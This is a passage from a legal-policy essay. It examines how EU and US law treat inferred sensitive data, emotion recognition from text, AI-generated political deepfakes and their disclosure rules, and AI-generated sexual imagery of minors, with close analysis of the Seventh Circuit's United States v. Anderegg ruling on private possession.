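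A company that followed this broad reading of the law would need explicit consent, or another exception, for much of its ordinary business. CIPL's *Simplification that Delivers* (2026), a report from a policy center that works with large companies, argues that this reading diverts limited compliance resources from risks that matter to people. CIPL would apply the special rules based on how a company uses data, what it intends and how much harm could result, rather than whenever a sensitive attribute is present. It thinks this would help with correcting bias and with healthcare, where organizations may need sensitive data to treat people properly.

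There is a good objection to at least the part about intent, which is that a shop that never analyzes its receipts can still lose them to a thief or hand them to the police, who may draw the conclusions that the shop didn't. For someone whose country punishes homosexuality, the records are dangerous even if the shop never analyzes them. An intent test also requires regulators to prove what a company was trying to find out, which the company knows much better than they do.

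### The plan to narrow the list

In November 2025 the European Commission prepared the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to simplify EU digital law. A leaked draft would have limited the extra protection of Article 9 to data that "directly reveal" a listed trait. Characteristics deduced through profiling or cross-referencing would no longer automatically have counted as sensitive, according to *EU Digital Omnibus Package*, a summary by the law firm Gibson Dunn. Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* says explicit statements such as "I am Muslim" would have kept the extra protection, but patterns such as visits to a health clinic or a political website would have lost it.

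The draft would have reopened the gap that the Court had closed. Companies would still have needed a legal ground to use inferred data, because it would have remained personal data, but legitimate interest could have been enough. *Why Digital Omnibus puts GDPR ePrivacy at risk* (2025), from the digital-rights network EDRi, objected that modern discrimination works through inference, since algorithms can guess at pregnancy or illness without anyone disclosing it. This is a strong objection to the word "directly", because an advertiser who wants to reach pregnant women doesn't need a customer to say she is pregnant if her purchases indicate it.

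The Commission dropped the change before it published the package on 19 November. Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' analyses, called it the most controversial proposal in the leaked version. Newman (2025) reported on 20 November, in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*, that Anu Talus was "quite relieved". Talus chairs the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators.

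The published package did include a new exception for AI, the proposed Article 9(2)(k), which would let developers train and run a system even though some sensitive data had ended up in it. They would have to try to keep such data out and remove any they found. If removal took disproportionate effort, they would have to stop the system from using the data in its outputs or disclosing it. The exception deals with sensitive facts that developers collect by accident. Even if a developer removed every statement about religion from a training set, the finished model could still deduce a user's religion from their other posts, so the Court's reading of Article 9 still matters when someone uses the model that way.

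### Personal for one company, anonymous for another

The Commission kept a different change, to the definition of personal data. Under its proposal, information would not be personal for a company that couldn't identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if somebody else, such as a later recipient, could.

The dispute goes back to a case about the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU authority that deals with failing banks. The SRB had sent comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors to the consulting firm Deloitte, with codes in place of their names. According to the law firm Legance (2026), Deloitte had no reasonable way to reverse the coding. In September 2025 the Court of Justice accepted that coded data are not necessarily personal data in every case and for everyone. Legance points out that under the Commission's approach, the same data set could be personal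 data for one company but not for another.

Supporters see this as common sense. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, argues that data should count as personal only for an organization with a realistic way to identify the people it describes, even if "someone, somewhere, with some imagined tool" could identify them. He complains that regulators have turned the GDPR into a "law of everything". CIPL also wants this relative test in the statute, because it doubts that court decisions alone will settle the question. They have in mind cases like a hospital giving coded records to a research firm that can't look anyone up. Treating the firm as though it could adds paperwork without protecting patients.

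Regulators and privacy groups disagree about what the Court decided. EDRi's *Beyond Simplification* argues that the SRB judgment depended on strict limits on access to the data and didn't establish a general rule. Under the Commission's wording, it says, advertising identifiers that follow people across websites could fall outside the GDPR for companies that don't know the users' names. People would also struggle to enforce their rights, since they would need to prove that the data were personal before they could demand to see them. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* quotes the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who said the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

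The deanonymization study weakens the case for applying the relative test to free text. In its draft preamble, the Commission treats identification as unlikely where it would take a disproportionate effort in "time, cost and labour". If an ordinary company can buy a good attempt at identification for a few dollars, it can hardly claim to lack the means. So for text, the relative test and the existing one may often lead to the same result. They can still differ for data such as a random advertising code, which contains no meaningful text for a language model to analyze.

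Member states rejected the new definition. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), which governments received in February, deleted the Commission's sentences and assigned the EDPB to issue guidelines on when coded data stop being personal. France and Poland welcomed the deletion in comments published in Table.Media's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), although Poland remained open to a solution that left the definition alone. According to Barczentewicz, what remained of the relative test had moved by May to the preamble, which helps interpret the law but isn't binding like an article. He objects that the EDPB would now help define the limits of its own jurisdiction, in opinions that courts generally won't review.

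The Council's negotiating position, agreed on 21 October 2026, keeps the existing definition of personal data. The argument has since moved to AI training. Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that companies could train AI on personal data if they had a legitimate interest, and that people would have a right to object. The privacy group noyb reads the text as far more permissive, claiming in *EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" for AI companies* (2026) that almost any use "in the context of AI" would automatically be lawful. Noyb may be overstating this, since the ordinary ground of legitimate interest and the right to object remain in Rudl's account, although Rudl also calls the legal basis shaky.

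EDRi also objects to a special rule for AI because it expects that other industries would then ask for their own exceptions. The GDPR regulates what people do with data, whatever technology they use. Marina Kaljurand, one of the members of the European Parliament responsible for the file, made a similar complaint about letting AI systems process sensitive data to detect bias. According to Barczentewicz, she warned that the "technological neutrality of the GDPR will no longer exist".

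None of this is law yet. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council. Members had proposed many changes by October, and noyb analyzed more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and related privacy rules in its *Ranking*. Until the two sides agree, the current definitions and the Court's three judgments stand.

### American definitions

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, but several states have privacy statutes that cover inferred data. How much that helps depends on each statute's wording.

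California's Consumer Privacy Act counts inferences as personal information when a business draws them to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, behavior or attitudes. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people can ask to see these inferences even if the business generated them itself or drew them from public records. The business doesn't have to reveal the trade secrets it used to produce them. But under the law as voters amended it in 2020, the right to deletion covers information that a business collected "from the consumer". A customer may therefore be able to see that a shop has labeled her as pregnant without being able to make it delete the label.

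California also has a list of sensitive information, and people can tell businesses to limit their use of it. This right applies only if the business collects or uses the information to infer characteristics about someone. A pharmacy that stores an address to deliver a parcel isn't affected, but one that uses the address to guess a customer's ethnic origin might be. The right therefore depends on the business's purpose, which the Court of Justice held to be irrelevant in Meta's case.

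Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 covers inferred data, but only about health. Companies generally need consent to collect or share consumer health data beyond what they need to provide a product or service the person requested. The definition of consumer health data covers "proxy, derivative, inferred, or emergent data by any means", including machine learning, but only when a company processes it to associate or identify someone with health information.

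This limit responds to the objection that everything becomes sensitive. Guidance from Washington's attorney general gives the example of a retailer that scored shoppers on how likely they were to be pregnant. The score is health data even though the retailer worked it out from ordinary purchases, but the purchases themselves are not health data if a shop only records them and draws no conclusions about health. Any test based on use has the same drawback. If a thief steals the raw receipts and does the scoring himself, the shop never held health data as the law defines it.

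California took the opposite approach when it added neural data to its list of sensitive data in 2024. The law defines neural data as information that comes from measuring activity in a person's central or peripheral nervous system and is "not inferred from nonneural information". If a headband measures brain activity and its software infers that the wearer is anxious, the measurements are neural data, and the inference probably is too. The same inference is not neural data if an employer's software makes it from the wearer's emails.

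Without some exclusion, every record of typing or walking might count as neural data, because everything people do involves their nervous system. The email software's conclusion could still be protected as an inference about a person's characteristics or as health information. But if the aim is to keep mental states private, the definition leaves out a much easier way to learn about them than recording brain activity, since few people wear a device that does that and nearly everyone writes messages.

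### Emotions read from text

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024 after chatbots had become widely known, has a similar gap. It bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban doesn't mention biometric data, but Article 3 defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission uses this definition to interpret the ban as covering only emotions inferred from biometric data.

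Under the guidelines, a system that infers emotion from the content of written text doesn't use biometric data, so the ban doesn't apply. The ban does cover systems that infer emotion from how a person types, such as the rhythm of their keystrokes, because that is biometric data. An employer therefore may not use a worker's typing rhythm to infer anger, but the AI Act's ban doesn't stop the employer from asking a language model how angry the worker's messages sound.

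The same applies to speech. A call center breaks the ban if it analyzes the tone of its workers' voices to find out who is frustrated, but probably doesn't if it has software transcribe the calls and analyzes only the words. The transcript leaves out some evidence, such as a shaking voice, but a language model can still learn a good deal from what someone says.

The limit was at least partly deliberate. In the Act's preamble, legislators questioned whether systems can reliably read emotions from faces and voices, since people express feelings differently across cultures and situations. They may also have wanted to exempt ordinary text analysis, which companies had used for years to sort customer complaints. But the preamble also mentions the imbalance of power between employers and workers, and workers have just as little power to refuse when an employer analyzes text.

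The GDPR covers some of what the AI Act's ban misses. An employer needs a legal ground to analyze workers' messages, and a score that reveals depression would be health data under the Court's reading of Article 9. But Article 9 doesn't list ordinary boredom or resentment, so a manager who ranks employees by how resentful their messages sound avoids both the AI Act's ban and the GDPR's strictest rules.

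## AI-generated political advertising and disclosure rules

American campaign laws require political groups to put their names on the ads they pay for, so that voters know who is trying to persuade them, but no federal rule requires advertisers to tell viewers whether the scene in an ad happened. This gap mattered less when faking an opponent's speech took a lookalike and a film crew. *Inside the New AI Slop Era of Texas Politics* (Shamy, 2026) reports that a Republican consulting firm took one day to make a deepfake (a realistic AI imitation) of a congressman with a Pomeranian, and won four industry awards for it.

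### What the federal rules depend on

Congress created the category of "electioneering communication" for ads that mention a candidate shortly before an election without openly asking for votes. Under the definition in the eCFR's *Electioneering communication*, an ad for a House or Senate race counts only if it meets four conditions:

1. A television or radio station, cable system or satellite system distributes it.
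2. It refers to a clearly identified candidate for federal office.
3. It runs within 60 days before a general election or 30 days before a primary.
4. At least 50,000 people in the candidate's district or state can receive it.

The regulation expressly exempts anything sent over the internet. Online ads fall under a separate rule on "public communications", which the Federal Election Commission (FEC) explains in *Advertising and disclaimers*. The rule covers an online message if someone has "placed or promoted" it "for a fee" on another person's website, device, app or advertising platform. A political committee that pays for such an ad must disclose in it who paid and whether a candidate authorized it. According to LexBlog, committees must also put these notices on their own websites and in mass emails, but they don't need them on social media posts that nobody pays to promote.

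The FEC deliberately chose payment as the trigger. In *Internet Communications* (2006), it reasoned that the expense of paid advertising set it apart from other uses of the internet, and it wanted most online speech to stay "free from campaign finance regulation". Payment was a reasonable proxy for an organized effort to reach many voters, and it spared people who blogged about politics in their spare time. The proxy began to miss some organized efforts once a free post could reach millions of people. Social media caused that gap, but AI has made it cheaper to fill those free posts with convincing video.

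Even when disclaimer rules apply to a political ad, they don't address whether its footage is real. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* (2024) says existing requirements appear to cover ads made with AI but don't require advertisers to disclose the AI content.

### Two ads from the Senate Republicans

In October 2025, during a government shutdown, the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC) posted a video of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, with AI-generated footage and voice. The video shows him telling a press conference, with a small grin, that every day of the shutdown "gets better for us". The news site NOTUS reported that Schumer had said this to a reporter in an interview without cameras. The committee put a small "AI Generated" tag in a corner of the video.

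An NRSC spokesperson told NOTUS that more than 100,000 newsletter subscribers had seen the quotation, and that the video had brought it over 1.7 million views "for $0". If the committee spent nothing on promotion, the rule on paid internet ads didn't apply. The electioneering rule didn't apply either, because the video was online and Schumer's seat wasn't up for election until 2028. That rule can cover a television ad that 50,000 people in a state are able to receive. The Schumer video had 34 times as many views, although they came from all over the country and some people probably watched it more than once.

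Senators disagreed about whether the video was deceptive. Elizabeth Warren said AI shouldn't be used to "put words in anyone's mouth", but these were Schumer's own words. Susan Collins, a Republican who co-sponsored a bill against deceptive AI in political ads, said she might accept the video if the quotation was accurate and the committee had labeled it. Her co-sponsor Josh Hawley called it "kind of on the border". But software had invented Schumer's manner in the video, and voters judge politicians partly by their manner. A remark that might sound like tactical analysis when made to a reporter can sound like gloating when made with a grin at a press conference.

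The committee went further in March 2026 with an 85-second online ad about James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Texas. In *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate*, Dale describes a lifelike double of Talarico that reads out his old posts about race, religion and transgender issues. Between posts, the double praises them with remarks such as "oh, this one is so touching". Dale found no evidence that Talarico ever made these remarks. A source familiar with the committee's thinking defended the ad as "Talarico's real words" but had no comment on the added remarks.

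If the NRSC paid to place this ad online, it had to identify itself as the sponsor. The electioneering rule didn't apply to online ads, and it wouldn't have applied to a television ad in March either, because the general election was almost eight months away. So the NRSC could invent Talarico's remarks without breaking either disclosure rule.

### Texas and its 30-day window

Texas had made some deepfakes a crime long before these ads appeared. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 751* (2019) covers anyone who creates a "deep fake video" and causes it to be published or distributed within 30 days of an election, intending to injure a candidate or influence the result. It defines such a video as one "created with the intent to deceive" that appears to show a real person "performing an action that did not occur in reality". The maximum penalty is a year in jail.

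This definition doesn't mention AI, so a deceptive video made with an actor or ordinary editing software could qualify. It also applies fairly well to real words placed in a false scene. Talarico wrote the posts but never read them on camera, so the ad shows an action that didn't occur. Proving intent to deceive would be harder, because the NRSC could point to its label and a prosecutor would have to argue that the label was too faint to count.

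A prosecutor would never have reached that argument in March, because the ad came out more than 30 days before any relevant election. The Schumer video doesn't fit the Texas law well either, since the law requires an intent to affect an election and the video was about a shutdown in Washington and a senator from New York.

Lawmakers have reason to limit such a ban to the final weeks before an election, when the victim has little time to reply. A short ban also restricts less speech. But a video posted 31 days before the election can stay online until election day, and people who share it later commit the offense only if they also created it. The law applies only to video, so it misses fake photographs and cloned voices on the phone, such as the imitation of President Biden used in calls to New Hampshire voters in 2024.

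Talarico himself had tried to remove the window. As a state representative, he introduced *H.B. No. 2795*, which would have banned deceptive deepfake videos year-round. The bill also covered altered images, for which a clear label would have been a defense. The window was still in force in 2026. Another bill, which would have required political ads to disclose AI content, passed the Texas House in 2025 but stalled in the Senate, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

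The dispute came back in September 2026, when the Democrat Vikki Goodwin filed a police complaint about AI ads by Dan Patrick, her opponent for lieutenant governor. Patrick's campaign said the ads were obvious parodies (Leggio, 2026, *Vikki Goodwin files police complaint on Dan Patrick ads*). Goodwin filed 43 days before the election, 13 days before the 30-day window opened.

The Dallas Express reports that the law applies only to state races, not federal ones, but the 2019 act contains no such limit. The law may be vulnerable in court. The Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, describes a ruling in which Texas's highest criminal court found a neighboring provision unconstitutional. That provision punished people who misrepresented the source of a campaign message and, like the 2019 law, required intent to injure a candidate or influence an election.

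### The Election Commission's technology-neutral reading

In 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen asked the FEC to clarify that the federal ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" covers deliberately deceptive AI content. The FEC received more than 2,000 comments. In September 2024 it chose to issue an interpretation of the existing law rather than begin writing a new regulation (*Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence*, 2024). The vote was 5–1, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Created Political Ad Use Limited by Decades-Old Law, FEC Says* (2024). The decision didn't require anyone to label AI-generated ads.

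The interpretation, *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024), calls the ban "technology neutral" because it applies whether a person commits the fraud with AI, forged signatures, altered documents or "any other means". But the ban covers only two kinds of conduct. First, federal candidates and their agents may not fraudulently present themselves as speaking or acting for another candidate or party in a way that damages that candidate or party. Second, nobody may fraudulently claim to act for a candidate or party to raise money.

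The NRSC is a party committee, not a candidate, so the first part wouldn't apply unless the committee was acting as a candidate's agent. The second part wouldn't apply unless the ad asked for money. Impersonating someone in an ad is also different from claiming to speak on their behalf. The Talarico ad carried the NRSC's logo, so a viewer who noticed it would know that Talarico's campaign hadn't made the ad, but could still believe that he had said everything in it.

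An ad by a rival candidate is harder to judge. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes a video from the campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican running for the Senate in Georgia. In it, Senator Jon Ossoff appears to say that he has "only seen a farm on Instagram". Collins was a federal candidate, so the FEC would have to decide whether his campaign had claimed to speak for Ossoff or had only lied about him. Public Citizen says in *FEC's Spineless 'Compromise' Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable* that the ban applies "exactly to deepfakes". The FEC left such questions to be decided case by case.

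The ban applies whatever technology is used, but it covers only certain kinds of pretense by certain people. Updating it for AI doesn't extend it to a party committee's ad that shows a false scene. Lindenbaum and Broussard (2024), two commissioners who voted for the interpretation, called it "a small piece of the puzzle" in *Statement on Interpretive Rule Regarding 52 USC 30124*.

The FEC hasn't been able to enforce even that part for more than a year and a half. It needs four members to approve enforcement actions, and on 2 December 2026 it had two. Greenwood (2026), in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, reports a backlog of more than 300 cases, nearly a third of them close to the five-year time limit. A Senate committee had just approved two nominees who would restore the quorum. The law stayed in force, and Garrett (2025) notes that the Department of Justice could still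 bring criminal cases.

### What the newer state laws cover

States have moved faster than Congress. By June 2026, more than 30 had passed a law on AI-generated media that applies to political advertising, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). Most of these laws require labels. WashU Law's *Regulating AI in Political Media* reports that many apply only for a set period before an election, typically 60 to 120 days.

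| Type of law | Examples | What triggers it | What can escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible or audible label | California (AB 2355), Michigan | AI-generated or altered content in political material, often only from campaigns or committees | Posts by ordinary users, and fakes made without AI |
| Ban near an election | Texas | A deceptive video, published within the window with intent to affect the election | The same video a few weeks earlier |
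| Ban that a label doesn't lift | Minnesota | An unauthorized deepfake of a candidate, made to injure the candidate or influence the election | Fakes that don't impersonate a candidate |
| Label in the file's metadata | Colorado, Washington | AI-generated content covered by the state's labeling law | Copies made by filming or recording a screen |
| Right to one's own likeness | Montana, Virginia | Use of a person's face or voice without permission | Invented crowds and events |

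Many state laws target content in which candidates appear to say or do things they didn't say or do. Whether such a law covers the Schumer video could depend on whether a court looks only at the words, which are accurate, or also at the press conference, which never happened. California's AB 2355 avoids this question by requiring political committees to label ads that AI has generated or substantially altered, whether or not their content is true. But the requirement applies only when AI is used, so a committee that hires an impressionist instead doesn't need the label.

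Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs the Center on Technology Policy at New York University, objects to that distinction. In *Questions over AI campaign parodies rise as regulations struggle to control it*, Jackson quotes him as saying that if lawmakers are worried about deceptive content, "it shouldn't matter if it's AI-generated or Photoshop-generated or an actor". He is right that the harm doesn't depend on how an ad was made, but officials can more easily check whether a committee used AI than whether its ad misleads, and few campaigns would agree to label their own ads misleading.

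Likeness laws let a candidate sue over a fake of herself, but nobody has an obvious claim if she uses AI to make her own rally look bigger. Dale reports that the campaign of Jasmine Crockett, who ran against Talarico for the Democratic nomination, wouldn't answer directly when journalists asked whether AI had generated the huge crowd in an ad for her.

Many of these laws also don't cover unpaid posts by ordinary users, though for a different reason than the federal rules. Reuters notes that many state laws bind political campaigns but not the social media users who may spread the same material. A campaign may therefore have to label a fake it posts for free, while a supporter who makes and posts one may not. Federal law could also limit what states can require. The FEC says that ads concerning only federal candidates don't have to follow state disclaimer laws in their notices of who paid.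 It is less clear whether such ads are also exempt from state AI labels, which give viewers a different kind of information.

It's hard to tell how much the laws have achieved. By July 2026, Michigan's had been used only once, by a state Senate candidate who sued over a false portrayal. Matthew Bierlein, a Republican who co-sponsored the law, credits it with steering campaigns away from realistic fakes and toward obvious satire. That may be true, but there was also plenty of obvious satire in states with weaker laws.

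### The rulings on California and Minnesota

American courts have long accepted rules that make advertisers identify themselves. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate political spending but upheld the disclaimer requirements. Laws about the content of political speech must meet a much stricter test under the First Amendment, which protects even many false statements. This may be one reason why older campaign law requires ads to disclose who paid for them but leaves it to opponents to dispute false claims.

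California passed two broad deepfake laws in 2024, and both failed in court. AB 2839 banned knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated election content. Christopher Kohls challenged it after making a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign ad with a synthetic voice. A federal judge suspended most of the law in October 2024 on First Amendment grounds and struck it down in August 2025. The law allowed labeled parody, but the required label would have filled the whole screen of Kohls's video. The other law, AB 2655, required large online platforms to block or label deceptive election content. According to WashU Law, the court struck it down for violating Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Those rulings did not cover AB 2355, the labeling law for political committees.

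Courts have also overturned Hawaii's law. Wiley's lawyers attribute the defeats in California and Hawaii to the lack of adequate exemptions for satire.

In the first test of Minnesota's ban, in January 2025, a federal judge refused to suspend it for reasons largely unrelated to whether it is constitutional. She held that Kohls, who also challenged this law, wasn't at risk because nobody would reasonably mistake his labeled parodies for the real thing, and that a state legislator who sued with him had waited too long to ask for urgent relief. WashU Law lists the statute as still under challenge. The ban is broader than a labeling law because a campaign can't comply by adding a disclosure, so the First Amendment question is harder for Minnesota to avoid.

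### Whether labels work

A label can only help people who notice it. The Talarico ad showed "AI GENERATED" in small text for about three seconds, then in smaller and fainter text for more than a minute. Hany Farid, a digital forensics professor at Berkeley, told Dale that he hadn't noticed the label when he first looked at the video. Brennen says research shows that voters typically miss disclaimers in ads.

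Lawmakers could make AI labels more visible by adopting standards like those in the FEC's rules for naming who paid for an ad. In a television ad, the written notice must take up at least 4% of the picture's height, last at least four seconds and contrast with the background. No federal rule requires an AI label, so there is no such federal standard for one.

Campaigns also have a reason to keep AI labels small. In a 2024 experiment, Brennen and colleagues found that an AI label on an attack ad lowered viewers' opinion of the candidate who ran it but did not improve their opinion of the target.

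Labeling a political message as AI-generated may not make it less persuasive, even if everyone reads the label. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some participants that an AI model had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average. About 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on persuasion. This makes sense for policy arguments, because an argument can be equally good whoever wrote it. The study doesn't show that people would react the same way to a fake video of a candidate.

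*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) describes three experiments with 673 participants in total. Participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing, and some were warned beforehand that the video was fake. Many of those warned still relied on the confession when they judged the person's guilt, including some who said they believed the warning. However, participants knew nothing else about the person, while voters often have firm opinions of a Senate candidate. Brennen doubts that political ads of any kind change many minds.

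These experiments used messages that were entirely AI-written or entirely fake, whereas the Talarico ad mixed real posts with invented remarks under a single label. A viewer who took "AI GENERATED" to mean everything was made up would wrongly dismiss posts Talarico had written, while one who knew the posts were real might assume the invented self-praise was real too. According to a note on X quoted by The Dallas Express, the ad used "his real past statements", which was true of the posts but not of the remarks between them. A more useful label would identify which words were real.

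### The European rules

The European Union regulates payment and authenticity in separate laws. Its regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, requires a label that identifies an ad as political and discloses its sponsor, the election it concerns, and whether the sponsor targeted particular groups. The definition of political advertising covers messages "normally provided for remuneration" and those that a party produces through "in-house activities". A European party's version of the Schumer video could therefore count as political advertising even if the party spent nothing to promote it. Like the American rules, the regulation covers who is behind a message, not whether the scene it shows happened.

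Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial, clearly and no later than when people first see it. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles real people, places or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". Because the definition includes events as well as people, it covers a fake scene even if the words spoken in it are true, and it would also cover an invented crowd. The duty applies whether or not anyone paid for the content and regardless of how soon an election is. Obvious satire still needs a disclosure, but it can be made in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

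This duty took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments passed that year, did not change that date but gave some companies more time to meet a related duty in the same article, which requires providers of AI generators to mark their output in a form that software can detect. Providers whose systems were already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

Article 50 still has gaps. It exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a voter who makes a fake at home doesn't have to label it. It also applies only to AI, so it doesn't require a party that films a convincing lookalike to tell viewers that the person is an actor.

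## Sexual imagery laws that assume a real photograph or a real victim

American bans on sexual images of children are based on the abuse of a real child, and the first laws against sharing adults' intimate images without consent assumed that someone had taken a real photograph. AI image generators can produce realistic pictures without either. Legislators have mostly closed the gap for adults by rewriting definitions. Part of the gap remains for images of children because of how the US Supreme Court has interpreted the First Amendment, and Congress can't change that interpretation by rewording a statute.

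### Why American law requires a real child

The First Amendment protects most images as speech, but not obscene ones. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene if, taken as a whole, it appeals to a prurient interest by community standards, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Governments may ban the sale and transport of such material. But in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had only kept obscene films at home, holding that a state has "no business" dictating what people read or watch there.

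*New York v. Ferber* (1982) held that states can ban child sexual abuse material (CSAM) whether or not it is obscene. The Court's main reason was that making it abuses a child. The material is also a permanent record of the abuse, so circulating it hurts the child again, and selling it gives people a motive to make more. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court allowed states to ban possession of CSAM even at home. It reasoned that Ohio wanted to destroy a market that exploited children, whereas Georgia, in *Stanley*, had been trying to control the defendant's mind.

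In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban to computer-generated images that appear to show a minor. The Supreme Court struck down that extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The Court explained that *Ferber* was about how the material was made, and that if no child took part, the material recorded no abuse and its circulation harmed no victim. The 1996 ban also wasn't limited to obscene images, so it could apply to works of serious value.

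The ruling did not consider a separate provision on "morphed" images, in which someone has altered an innocent picture of a real child, because nobody had challenged it. The Court noted that these images affect the interests of real children and so are closer to the images in *Ferber*. The Kentucky Attorney General has since argued in a court brief that the First Amendment doesn't protect sexual images altered to include an identifiable person's face, even if they aren't obscene.

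Congress tried again in 2003 with a statute that covers a "visual depiction of any kind" if it is obscene and shows a minor engaged in sexually explicit conduct. The statute applies to drawings and sculptures as well as computer images, and it expressly doesn't require that the minor exist. This wording isn't tied to any technology, but because the statute relies on obscenity instead of abuse, the limit from *Stanley* applies to it. The table shows what governments may ban under these precedents, as two federal appeals courts have read them.

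| Material | Distribution | Possession at home |
|---|---|---|
| Shows a real child, obscene or not | Can be banned | Can be banned |
| Obscene, with no real child | Can be banned | Protected |
| Not obscene, with no real child | Protected | Protected |

These cases only partly fit the pattern in which AI brings back the harm a rule was meant to prevent. Police who search for a coat instead of a face still track the person. But generating an image of a nonexistent child doesn't cause the abuse that justified *Ferber*, so the government has to show that the image causes some other harm.

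### United States v. Anderegg

A federal appeals court applied these precedents to AI on 25 August 2026. The Seventh Circuit covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and Judge Lee (2026), in *United States v. Anderegg*, wrote for all three members of the panel. Prosecutors allege that Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, used an image generator to make obscene images of minors and sent some of them to a child on Instagram. Meta, which owns Instagram, had reported the messages in October 2023. Anderegg faces four charges under the 2003 statute:

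1. Producing the images.
2. Distributing them.
3. Transferring them to someone under 16.
4. Possessing at least one of them.

The trial judge dismissed the possession charge, because *Stanley* protects possession at home, and kept the other three. The government appealed and lost. The Seventh Circuit held only that the possession provision is unconstitutional as applied to Anderegg, so prosecutors can still use it in other circumstances. The government had conceded that the images didn't show a real child and couldn't be linked to one, and that it would rely solely on his having the material at home to prove the possession charge.

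The full opinion, reproduced in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), first addresses two attempts to distinguish the case from *Stanley*. The 2003 statute applies only if the image, or something used to produce it, has crossed a state or national border. Prosecutors planned to show that Anderegg's computer had done so and that he had downloaded the image generator from the internet, and they argued that he was therefore charged with more than private possession. The court replied that such requirements exist mainly to give Congress the power to legislate, and that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. This answer is persuasive because nearly every laptop in Wisconsin came from outside the state, so the government's argument would leave *Stanley* with almost no effect in federal cases.

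The government also argued that *Stanley* covers only obscene material about adults. It relied on a 2008 opinion in which the Supreme Court wrote that governments may not criminalize possession of "obscene material involving adults". The Seventh Circuit read this phrase as shorthand for the usual distinction between obscenity and CSAM. The decision in *Stanley* had depended on where the man kept his films, regardless of what they showed.

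The ruling doesn't make it legal to generate such images at home. Generating them is production as well as possession, and Anderegg's production charge stands. The appeal concerned only possession, so the Seventh Circuit didn't decide whether *Stanley* also protects private production. The 2003 statute also punishes receiving obscene images from someone else. The ruling therefore matters most when police find files in a home and prosecutors can't prove where they came from.

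### Harms that don't require a real child in the picture

*Stanley* left room for governments to override the right to private possession for compelling reasons. The government argued that obscene virtual images could endanger real children in several ways. The Seventh Circuit found that the Supreme Court had rejected all of these arguments in 2002.

Offenders groom children by showing them sexual images to persuade them to take part in abuse. Congress found in 1996 that computer-generated images work as well for this as real ones, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that the government can't ban speech fit for adults just because it may reach children. Judge Lee accepted that realistic AI images may be more dangerous than the cartoons and video games of that period, but said his court had no authority to depart from that ruling. Anderegg still faces the charge of sending images to a minor,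 so in his case the law already punishes the more dangerous act.

The government argued that viewing such images can encourage abuse by making sex with children seem normal. *Free Speech Coalition* requires a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and abuse than the government showed in 2002. This argument was probably the government's best chance to win, because new evidence could have distinguished the case from *Free Speech Coalition*, but the court found that the government's lawyers had only restated the old arguments.

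The judges looked at some of the research themselves and found it inconclusive. In a 2021 report, the US Sentencing Commission found that 43.9% of people sentenced for possessing child pornography had engaged in aggravating conduct before or during the offense. But in a 2012 report, the Commission said most research suggests that viewing such material doesn't cause people to commit sex offenses if they have no other risk factors. The 43.9% figure doesn't contradict this, because people already inclined to abuse children may also be more likely to collect images.

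The government argued that banning virtual images would reduce demand for real ones. The Supreme Court found this implausible because, if buyers thought the two were interchangeable, few producers would risk prison by abusing a real child. AI should strengthen the Court's reasoning, since convincing fakes now cost very little to make. But that reasoning holds only if buyers don't care whether the child is real, and some may want real images because they are real. A few criminal cases involve people who had both kinds, so one doesn't always replace the other. These cases can't show what happens to the market as a whole.

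To convict someone of possessing CSAM at home, prosecutors must prove that the child is real. A defendant can now claim that AI made the picture, and investigators may spend weeks looking for a child who doesn't exist. Banning both real and AI-generated images would avoid the problem, but the Supreme Court rejected this argument for a ban in 2002, holding that the government can't suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech.

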